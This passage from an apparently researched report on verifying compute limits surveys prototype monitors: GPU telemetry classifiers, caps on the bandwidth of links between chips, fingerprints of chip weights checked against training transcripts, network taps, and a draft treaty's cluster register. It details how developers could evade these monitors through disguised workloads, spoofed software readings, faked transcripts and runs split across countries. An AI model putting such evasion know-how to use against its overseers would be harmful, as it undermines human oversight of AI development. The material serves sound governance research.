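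A monitor can reduce the burden of inspections by questioning the customer first. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers request an explanation or evidence, as banks do with suspicious payments. A company that has trained five separate models could show the results for each one.

Information about customers' computing jobs is commercially sensitive. Fist asks whether a French AI company would want an American cloud provider, which is often a direct competitor, to track the models the company is developing. A rival could work out how large the company's next model will be from its total chip-hours alone. According to Tan, providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, although they are technically able to.

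Sharing data among providers could also break US competition law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or new legislation, and note that American regulators have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries their lists share without revealing the rest. If one provider has 40 large customers, another has 30, and two appear on both lists, each provider learns only about those two. The method finds a match only if both lists use the same identifier, so it would miss a company that used a different subsidiary at each provider unless the lists also included the subsidiaries' owners.

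Cooperation between countries will probably be harder to arrange. Tan expects objections from governments that would lose revenue and have to accept American rules for data centres in their territory, and some customers might switch to Chinese chips. Egan and Heim propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Without such a body, a company could split a training run, using 6×10^25 operations in a country that reports and the same number in one that doesn't. The monitor would then have an accurate record of only half the run, which is below the threshold.

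## Two prototype monitors: chip readings and limits on links

Comparing jobs across cloud accounts works only if each provider can tell which of its machines are training a model. Seferis and Fist's test would miss small fragments such as a single Covenant-72B peer. Two prototypes from mid-2026 work closer to the chips. One uses sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips to infer whether a chip is training. The other limits how much data groups of chips can exchange, so that training across several groups becomes impractically slow.

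One researcher on the first prototype works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a member of the institute's governance team supervised the second. The institute has published a proposal for an international agreement to restrict large training runs. Both teams have published code, so others can check their results.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the first approach. Their monitor records nine figures from each chip once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's management software already supplies these figures, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. Collecting more detailed counters slows jobs much more. WAVE,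 a system that uses them to tell types of inference apart, makes jobs take at least 13 times as long.

None of the nine readings contains code, training text or weights. A cloud provider could therefore use them without access to its customers' secrets.

The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200s that Covenant-72B's peers used. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished model, and 185 did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or simulating physics. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

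The monitor divides each recording into 30-second stretches and calculates 166 statistics for each one, including how much the power draw varied and whether it rose and fell regularly. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the stretch. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees' combined results give a probability that the chip was training.

Training leaves a trace in these readings partly because the backward pass makes it use roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. But a monitor doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, so it can't identify training by high energy use alone. Other single measurements are also unreliable. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 setups that did no training, and in 35% of them the arithmetic intensity (the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory) fell within the range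 typical of training. Patterns over time distinguished training from other work much better.

### How well the classifier worked

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the stretches in which a chip was training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. It was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings.

When the researchers left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99% every time. A regulator might therefore not need to build a new classifier for each new chip. However, the training data had to cover a variety of chips, because classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

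Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds of inventing disguises and then improving the classifier to detect them, the researchers produced 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise that was new to a regulator, they trained the classifier on everything except one family and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without knowledge of how the classifier worked. The researchers designed the other two as if they were an attacker who could study the classifier, and including these lowered the average to 92.2%.

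These averages are too reassuring because they give every family equal weight, while a developer with something to hide would look for the disguise that worked best. Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families, and the lowest rates were 59% for an attacker without inside knowledge and 43% for one with it. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case, so a regulator would need to keep collecting examples. The regulator would also have to keep its working version of the classifier secret. Rahman and Tajdari released theirs so that others could try to defeat it, which makes sense for research but would be risky in enforcement.

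The classifier did better when training used several chips. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable ways. This result matters more to a regulator than the single-chip results because training a large model takes many chips. However, the tests used at most eight chips in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. They do not show whether the same accuracy would hold in a cluster of thousands of chips.

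*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier assessment, was more pessimistic. It predicted that a government could fool such classifiers with a fairly small loss of speed. It suggested giving inspectors temporary access to a data centre's code while they recorded its chips' readings. After leaving, the inspectors could use those recordings as a baseline for judging later work. The classifier's perfect record on disguises it had been trained on gives this idea some support, since examples from the site should also help it recognise permitted work.

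### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a false-positive rate of 3.06% produces mostly false alarms if few machines are training. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 machines and 1 in 100 is training a model without having declared it:

Training machines flagged: 100 × 98.9% ≈ 99

Other machines flagged: 9,900 × 3.06% ≈ 303

Share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

About one flag in four would be correct. If 1 machine in 1,000 were training, that share would drop to about 3%. In the researchers' tests, 97% of flags were correct, but more than half of the data came from training.

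Because the classifier produces a probability, a monitor can choose a different threshold for flagging a workload. A regulator searching for secret training could set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider that didn't want to bother its customers could set a higher one.

Watching for longer would help too, by reducing random false alarms. If errors occurred at random and the monitor flagged a machine as soon as one 30-second stretch looked like training, it would flag more than 80% of machines that weren't training within half an hour. If it flagged a machine only when most of an hour's readings looked like training, it would avoid nearly all of these errors. But some errors are probably not random, since an unusual service that the classifier mistakes for training once may well keep looking like training. The published rates don't measure how often such errors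 persist over a long job.

The false-positive rate could also be higher in a commercial data centre. The tests did not include services that answer many users at once, which are among the most common uses of AI chips, or large data-processing jobs. A rise from 3% to 6% in the example above would cut the share of flags that are correct from about one in four to about one in seven.

### What a correct flag leaves open

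The classifier detects only whether a machine is training, which is the first step in attribution. The peers that trained Covenant-72B typically each used one machine with eight B200s, which is within the range that Rahman and Tajdari tested, so the classifier might have found fragments too small for Seferis and Fist's method. A monitor with access to every peer would then have had about 24 flagged machines at any one time. But the readings would not have shown whether those machines were training one model together or separate models, as 24 universities might.

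The readings don't help much with estimating total computation either. Nvidia's GPU utilization metric measures the share of time the chip was doing any work at all, not how close it came to its top speed, so two chips with readings of 100% could be performing very different numbers of operations per second.

In a reinforcement learning run such as INTELLECT-2, the classifier would correctly label the generating nodes as running a model, so it would miss their contribution to training.

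### Protecting the readings from tampering

The classifier is easiest to trust when the suspect is a cloud customer, because the provider collects the readings and the customer controls only the programs it runs. A company that owns its chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them, which would make even a perfect classifier useless.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a monitor would need in this case:

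1. The readings must come from the chip by a route that the owner cannot alter.
2. A key built into the hardware must sign them, and the system must reject old readings sent a second time.
3. The machine must prove that it is running the approved monitoring software and classifier.

The researchers assumed these protections in their experiments but did not build them, so the classifier is closer to ready for use in clouds than in a company's own data centre.

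An electricity meter can be used to check the power a GPU reports. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket during 49 different jobs. The rest of the computer used about 70 to 80 watts for ordinary jobs, but 180 to 230 watts for some of the disguised jobs, because the disguise put more load on other parts of the machine. An inspector who could install a meter would have evidence that does not pass through the owner's software.

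The classifier also works only with Nvidia chips so far. Google trains many of its models on chips it designs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei make AI chips too. Extending the method to these chips would mean finding equivalent readings and collecting new examples.

### From RAND's Fixed Set to a limit on links

The second prototype avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, rather than trying to work out what each chip is doing. Replicas must synchronise to train together, but copies of a model that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another. If the connections are slow enough, the groups can still serve customers but can't efficiently train one model.

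Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed limiting the links between chips in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". Chips in the set could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside it. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the aim was to stop "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer", which would help to enforce export controls. Sastry and colleagues described a similar "compute cap" in the same year and left the choice of bandwidth to later research.

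A set fixed in hardware would be difficult to maintain because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the owner has to replace them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the chips would have to detect unauthorised changes and stop working, and that only a trusted body such as a regulator could approve a new arrangement.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed putting the limit in the networking equipment instead. This could work with existing chips. A data centre would divide its chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a switch that slowed the connections between pods. Inspectors and security cameras would check that nobody had changed the switch or added other links. Enclosing each pod in a metal cage could block signals from hidden radio equipment.

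To find a suitable limit, the report used Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with a new batch about every 6.2 seconds. It assumed that a pod of 128 H100s would either exchange a full gradient after each batch or process 40,000 tokens a second for customers, at 17 bits per token:

Training: 405×10^9 × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

Inference: 40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

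Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. By the same calculation, distributed training that synchronised a hundredth as often and sent a hundredth as much data each time would need about 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second (one megabit per second) would be just enough for inference and would make even this kind of training take about 100 times as long.

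Pipeline parallelism sends less data than gradient exchange does, but it would also be very slow under this limit. Even with intermediate results compressed a hundredfold, as Pluralis reports doing, the training run in the report's example could process only about 1,250 tokens a second. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take about 25 years.

### Testing the limit on two machines

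In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured this difference on real chips. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100s, and installed software that recorded the traffic between the machines. They then trained two small language models and ran already trained models that produced text, images and video.

| Activity | Traffic between the two machines |
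|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 1 megabyte per second |
| Generating images | Up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Video used less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to generate. On these figures, a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow all three types of inference and stop ordinary training almost completely.

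In the arrangement the researchers outlined, an auditor proposes a limit, and the company can ask for a higher one if it shows that its services need it. The company installs the auditor's software, attests that the software covers every link and that nobody has altered the figures, and gives the auditor access to the results. The auditor can use the limit to trigger an alert or ask the company to enforce it as a hard cap.

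Four chips are very few, however, and the proposed limit may be too low for a larger system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a modern group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone. This is above their limit and 17 times the earlier estimate for a pod of 128 H100s. The 700 kilobytes per second came from generating one image every two seconds, so a popular image service would need a much higher limit, which would leave more bandwidth for training.

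### The DiLoCo test

DiLoCo was designed for slow connections, so limits on links may not prevent its use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warned that such limits might quickly lose their effect as distributed training improved. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps.

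DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged it. The remaining bursts were thousands of times larger than the traffic from text inference. Spreading them over the whole run would probably not have hidden it. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would have taken about 83 minutes to send. If the DiLoCo run lasted as long, its traffic averaged about 20 megabytes per second, 20 times the proposed limit.

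It is less clear whether a hard cap would have stopped the run. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours, which would make the 83-minute run roughly 20 times as long. That is a severe delay, but smaller than the hundredfold slowdown the researchers give as an example of a prohibitive one. The stricter limit of 1 megabit per second would slow the run about 160-fold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic form of DiLoCo, and newer methods compress their updates much more. In a full round of the Covenant-72B run, for example, each peer uploaded about 2 gigabytes and downloaded 38. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second in each direction, the download alone would have taken more than ten hours. A round would have lasted about 11 hours instead of 21 minutes, and the whole run over seven years instead of about three months. The cap would therefore have been effective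 against the largest well-documented run of this kind, though by a much smaller margin than against ordinary training.

### Loading models, reinforcement learning and other gaps

A cap also slows permitted work, because a machine has to load a model's weights before it can serve the model. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of weights, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, measuring total traffic over a longer period, or passing the weights through a server that the auditor trusts and can use to check them.

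These exceptions matter for reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin worry could escape the limit because so much of the work is inference. But INTELLECT-2's generating nodes needed 62 gigabytes of new weights every 20 to 30 minutes, and under the cap each download would take about 17 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests opening the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. The nodes would then be using weights around a hundred rounds old, whereas Prime Intellect found no loss of quality in tests with weights up to four rounds old. A cap with rare exceptions could therefore obstruct this kind of training, although nobody has tested this. Methods that change only a small part of a model's weights could be a bigger loophole, because their updates are much smaller.

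The cap has no effect on training inside a single pod. If 128 H100s run at 36% of their peak rate, as INTELLECT-1's did, they perform about 4.6×10^16 operations per second. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model in about 25 days, but would take almost seven years to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Limits on links are therefore much better suited to enforcing high thresholds than low ones.

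The current prototype is also easy to deceive, or "trivially spoofable" in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's words, because its software runs on machines that the inspected company controls. It checked traffic only every 15 seconds and did not cover every channel the machines could use to communicate. The researchers found the total data sent over an hour more reliable than readings of momentary transfer speed, and suggested an alert at 2 gigabytes per hour.

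A hard cap in separate equipment would be more dependable, since the company could not exceed it by misreporting its traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a parallel project by Amodo, which has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with network processors separate from the AI chips. An inspector would still have to verify that data could not leave the pod another way.

The researchers think an engineering team could install the software version of the system in a couple of person-weeks at little cost. It reveals how much data moves but not what the data contains, unlike network taps, which record the traffic itself. Even before any law required the system, a company could adopt it voluntarily to support a claim that it isn't training new models.

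### Classifying machines or slowing them down

The two monitors would respond very differently to the fragments that have caused trouble in earlier cases.

| Fragment | Chip readings | Limit of 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B peer | Probably flagged as training | About 30 times slower |
| INTELLECT-2 generating node | Classified as running a model | New weights arrive too late |
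| Pod training a model alone | Probably flagged as training | No effect |
| Volunteer's home computer | Outside the system | Outside the system |

With the classifier, the monitor still has to find out which flagged machines belong to the same run and how much computation they performed in total. A cap makes much of that work unnecessary. If pods can't usefully train together, a regulator no longer has to prove that two of them share a model, and the most computation one pod could perform roughly limits the size of any single run. But a cap restricts everyone, including companies whose training is legal. A country that permits large training runs but wants developers to report them could hardly impose it on every data centre. A cap fits better with a ban on large runs, or with sites that a company has declared inference-only.

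At such a site, the cap would deal with training spread over several pods, while the chip readings could reveal a pod training by itself.

Neither method works on chips that the monitor doesn't know about or can't reach. Few volunteers would install a classifier that reported them to a regulator, and a typical home connection can upload data over seven times as fast as the proposed cap would allow for an entire pod.

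## Checking declared runs against the chips

The two prototypes start from a machine and try to infer or restrict what it is doing, but a monitor can also start from the developer's own account. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers declare their training runs and inspectors check that those runs account for the work the chips have done. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6×10^23 operations to train.) The scheme covers data-centre chips, whether they are in one building or several, and Shavit intended it to work even if a government tried to cheat.

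### Fingerprints, transcripts and replay

The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce, and keeps the hash where the owner can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
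3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies the matching copy of the weights and the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. Verifiers replay a few segments of the transcript. They load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data up to the next, and compare their result with the developer's.

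Chips introduce small random errors, so two repetitions of the same training slowly diverge. Verifiers therefore accept any replay whose result is within a set distance of the original. Only the stored copy of the weights has to match its fingerprint exactly.

To protect trade secrets, the developer at first gives the verifiers only hashes of the transcript. The replay then takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small, isolated group of chips that both sides trust. The verifiers learn whether the transcript passed, but not what was in it.

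If the scheme works, it solves the linking and summing problems together. A genuine transcript covers the whole run, so a developer who has to explain a fingerprint from any one chip must account for the model's size and number of training tokens, and 6ND then gives the total compute. The size of the fragment doesn't matter, and even a job that Seferis and Fist's method would discard as "non-training" leaves fingerprints. The drawback is that developers have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a piece of a model's weights doesn't reveal whether the run was large.

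Shavit suggests checking inference in a similar way, which would help with reinforcement learning. A node that generated reasoning traces for INTELLECT-2 would have logged fingerprints of weights that also appear in the training run's transcript. These fingerprints would link the node to the run even though it did no training, but they would not show how much text it had generated.

The main technical weakness is that a developer might fake a transcript. Shavit's replay step comes from proof of learning, a method for proving that a developer trained a model, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021. Other researchers later found ways to fool it. Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the run's true history and may be willing to use more computation on a fake than on the run itself. He left a provably secure method to future work. In the meantime, verifiers could keep some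 of their tests secret, since the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing how they will check it.

A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To expose this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed, so a start from trained weights would stand out. But much ordinary development starts from a trained model, as INTELLECT-2 did from QwQ-32B, so the rule would need an exception for starting models that have their own transcripts.

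### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share f of the listed chips did undeclared work, and inspecting such a chip always reveals it, then n random inspections find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of an owner's chips took part in a run (f = 1%), inspecting 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one that did. The number of inspections is the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 10 million.

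In Shavit's scheme a chip may have taken part without logging anything. If a chip logs r times a day on average, at random moments, the chance that it has logged at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−rt). The probability of finding the run becomes:

1 − (1 − f × (1 − e^(−rt)))^n

Shavit's example uses one log every ten days on average (r = 0.1) and 30 days of work, which gives each chip a 95% chance of holding a fingerprint. The number of inspections needed rises only from 230 to 242.

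Spreading the run over more chips makes it easier to find. Suppose the developer uses 30% of the chips for one day instead of 1% for 30 days. Each chip in the run has only a 9.5% chance of having logged anything, but there are 30 times as many such chips, so 80 inspections are enough. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the developer, because the run lasts through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that even making the run 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

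A run of fixed size is harder to find in a larger stock of chips because it uses a smaller share of them. The table applies Shavit's formula, with his assumptions, to the thresholds in current law. It gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of finding a run among 100,000 H100s with one owner, and among Epoch AI's estimated world total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

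| Size of run (FLOP) | Among 100,000 chips | Among 15.7 million chips | Inspectors needed worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 76 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 10^25 | 760 | 120,000 | 120 |
| 10^23 | 76,000 | 12 million | 12,000 |

The worldwide figures matter most for scattered training. If several owners each contribute a few chips, an inspector who audits one of them will probably find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the global stock, which works however the participants divide the run. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A body of that size could look for runs at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but not at the threshold for a general-purpose model.

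Shavit calculates these numbers by assuming that chips always work at their peak rate. At a more realistic third of that rate, a run would occupy three times as many chips, so a third as many inspections would be enough. But a fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip logged it after the run had crossed the threshold, so the 90% applies to runs of twice the stated size. To catch a run at the threshold itself with the same confidence, inspectors would have to do twice as many inspections.

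The calculation also covers only chips that run the logging firmware. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling, and expected that owners would have to exempt some chips until such a method existed. The telemetry classifier might now help to decide which chips to exempt.

### What scattered training does to a transcript

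The scheme assumes all the chips hold parts of one model and update it together, so a single series of checkpoints explains every fingerprint. DiLoCo breaks this assumption. If eight replicas each take 500 inner steps between synchronisations, a chip that logs at step 217 holds weights that differ from the last shared version and from those of every other replica.

A fuller transcript could fix this. It would have to include, for each replica, the training text in order, the running averages that guide the replica's updates, and the update the replica sent at the end of each round. To check the fingerprint, verifiers would start from the last shared weights and replay 217 steps of that one replica.

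Such a transcript would also let verifiers check that no replica was missing. In the earlier example with two replicas, averaging their changes moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.46. If the developer declared only the first replica, the weight should have moved to 0.44 instead. A missing replica would leave a similar discrepancy in billions of weights. Repeating the averages takes very little computation compared with training, so verifiers could do it for every round and replay the training only for a sample.

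Storage would be the main cost. For Covenant-72B, a precise copy of the weights and the two running averages take 12 bytes per weight:

One replica: 72.7×10^9 × 12 bytes ≈ 0.87 terabytes

About 17 replicas, saved in each of 6,190 rounds: ≈ 92 petabytes

Saving only every hundredth round would reduce this to about 0.9 petabytes, plus the 210 terabytes of accepted updates. But a verifier would then have to replay up to 100 rounds of 20 minutes each to reach a particular fingerprint, which would take up to 33 hours on a machine like the peer's.

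Late updates are a smaller problem. Because Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo don't make every replica wait for the others, the finished model depends on when updates arrive as well as on data and settings. Verifiers could reproduce the model if the transcript recorded which versions each merge combined and when each replica received the result.

Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, to make the transcript harder to fake. They can't do this in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during the run. The transcript could instead store the generated text with the version of the weights that produced it. INTELLECT-2's TOPLOC proofs already link the text to the weights.

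The problem of mixed hardware can be only partly solved. The transcript can record which type of chip computed each fragment, but verifiers also need a chip of that type for the replay. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type, which is feasible for a few kinds of data-centre chip but much less so for a run like Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer GPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could convert their code to run on the verifier's hardware. Verifiers could also imitate the original chip in software, but an expert they interviewed put the cost at around 10,000 times that of using the real chip. Accepting larger differences between the original and the replay would make it easier for a dishonest developer to fake a transcript.

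Inspectors can only pick chips listed in the directory, so they can't find a run that uses only unlisted chips, however many listed ones they inspect. If a run uses both, the listed chips still log fingerprints, and the averages in an honest transcript would include updates that no listed chip could have produced. Shavit thought a directory was achievable for new chips because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features. He excluded consumer devices on principle, since including them would mean monitoring people's own computers.

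A decentralised run also needs somebody to keep the transcript. Covenant-72B's peers could delete their updates, and a peer that left would normally take its running averages with it. An organiser could refuse to accept an update until the peer handed over its records, but a run without an organiser would have nobody to enforce this.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors who can't read fingerprints from the chips can still compare declared work with the time the chips were active. Baker and colleagues describe this as compute accounting. Verifiers first replay random segments to confirm that a declared run is genuine, and then work out how many chip-hours it should have taken:

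Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a company's 10,000 H100s were active for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and it declares a run of 10^25 operations. Assuming 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, and the company has to explain the other 14.7 million. But if its chips achieved 50%, the run took only 5.6 million. The company would then have 1.4 million chip-hours it doesn't have to explain, enough for another 2.5×10^24 operations.

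That is a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, but four companies with the same gap could together reach it, so errors that are tolerable at one site can add up to a complete run across several. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that efficient companies don't gain spare hours they needn't account for. Honest companies with inefficient software would then seem to have hours they can't explain, and the verifiers might have to help them improve the software.

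Sensors that measure power draw or temperature could show when chips were active without relying on the owner's software. Their readings can't be converted directly into a count of operations, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a trusted cluster for the replays "a tall order" between rival states, and warns that progress in distributed training will make these checks harder to secure against cheating.

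### Network taps

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would hash the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while the operator stored the data itself. An auditor would later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The sampling formula is the same as for chips. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

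Neither the operator nor the auditor would have to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the auditor, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also rewrite the traffic's timing and technical labels, which could otherwise be used to hide a message. A demonstration model is estimated to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

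Replicas in different data centres synchronise through the connections that these taps would cover. The taps would record one fingerprint when an update left a site and another when it arrived at the next. If both taps divided the data into the same blocks, matching fingerprints could link the two sites without revealing the weights. The design concentrates on data centres that serve customers, so someone would still have to work out how to use it for this purpose. It would also make it harder to get the results of undeclared training out of a data centre, but it wouldn't stop the training itself.

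Taps between the chips of a cluster would record much more. Baker and colleagues think these records could show whether the cluster had run only the declared code, but they call the necessary analysis an unsolved problem. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware that connects the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a developer show it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In principle, this could replace both the replay and the trusted cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two ways to apply such proofs to training. One proves every training step and combines the proofs into a single certificate for the whole run. The other proves only that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses. The second takes less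 computation because the work doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but for the same reason a monitor can't use it to determine how much computation the run took.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the overhead of proving inference at 100 to 200 times the original computation. This figure does not cover training, but if proving each training step took 100 times as much computation as the step itself, a run of 10^25 operations would need another 10^27 for its proof, whereas replaying 1% of the run would take 10^23.

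The models in this research are also small. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it estimates the resources needed for each size by measuring individual operations on artificial data, one 512-token text at a time, and adding up the results. It does not include a complete training run with a proof at 13 billion parameters. Only one of the earlier systems in its comparison had published code, and that system proves the training of logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model.

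If the computation needed to produce proofs fell far enough, they would suit scattered training well, because each replica could prove its own steps and verifiers wouldn't need a copy of every type of chip. But proof of one run is no evidence against others, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

### Six layers and how far each has got

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Each layer should be able to do this alone, with the others as backup.

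| Layer | Current state | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | On sale in some chips | Protection against an owner who attacks the chip |
| Network taps | Designs | Suitable devices, reliable analysis of the traffic |
| Analog sensors and replay | Replay tested in small experiments, accounting only designed | Trusted clusters, tests that catch fakes |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields | Regular contact between AI staff and inspectors |
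| Interviews with staff | In use in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a coordinated lie |
| National intelligence | In use | Evidence of how well it works for AI |

Existing chip features include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed test on secret data. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot project with Anthropic. There is also an open-source prototype of certificates that record how a chip produced a result. Shavit's weight-logging firmware and complete chip directory remain designs.

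Weak chip security is a serious obstacle for any scheme that relies on the chips' logs. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Shavit also expected a determined owner to defeat the protections, so the inspectors in his scheme examine chips for physical damage.

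The three layers that rely on people are the most ready to use. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any large developer that hid a run would need many employees to keep quiet. This protection could weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues concede that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the three technical layers, which focus on AI chips. They think the other three layers could still work because such a network would involve many accomplices. But volunteers may not know that a run breaks any rule, and even if one came forward, the regulator would still need the network's records to calculate the run's total compute.

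## A proposed register of every cluster above 16 H100s

Shavit's inspectors can only examine chips that appear in a directory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would create a directory of almost every group of AI chips larger than a couple of servers and keep those chips under permanent monitoring. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI that is far better than humans at every mental task, because they think it could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the register and coordinate inspections.

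### Limits on training

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of total compute in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Developers could train freely below 10^22. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it would ban further training runs above 10^23 operations.

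The draft treaty's definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that train trial models to find good settings. Such a search would count as a separate training run under the treaty, whereas the EU's count leaves out many discarded experiments. The definition does not mention synthetic data. It treats training after the first stage as a separate run, but unlike the EU's cumulative count, the draft has no rule for adding these runs together.

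### What counts as a cluster

The register covers hardware, whatever its owner uses it for. An owner has to register any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or about 1.58×10^16 operations per second. That is about 6,300 times lower than the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, and 47 times lower than the one in the new US rule on remote access. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three tests:

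1. They are in the same place.
2. The total bandwidth between the machines is more than 25 gigabits per second.
3. They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The location test is the easiest for an inspector to apply. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Taken literally, the test would also require adding up the chips of unrelated tenants who rent space in the same building.

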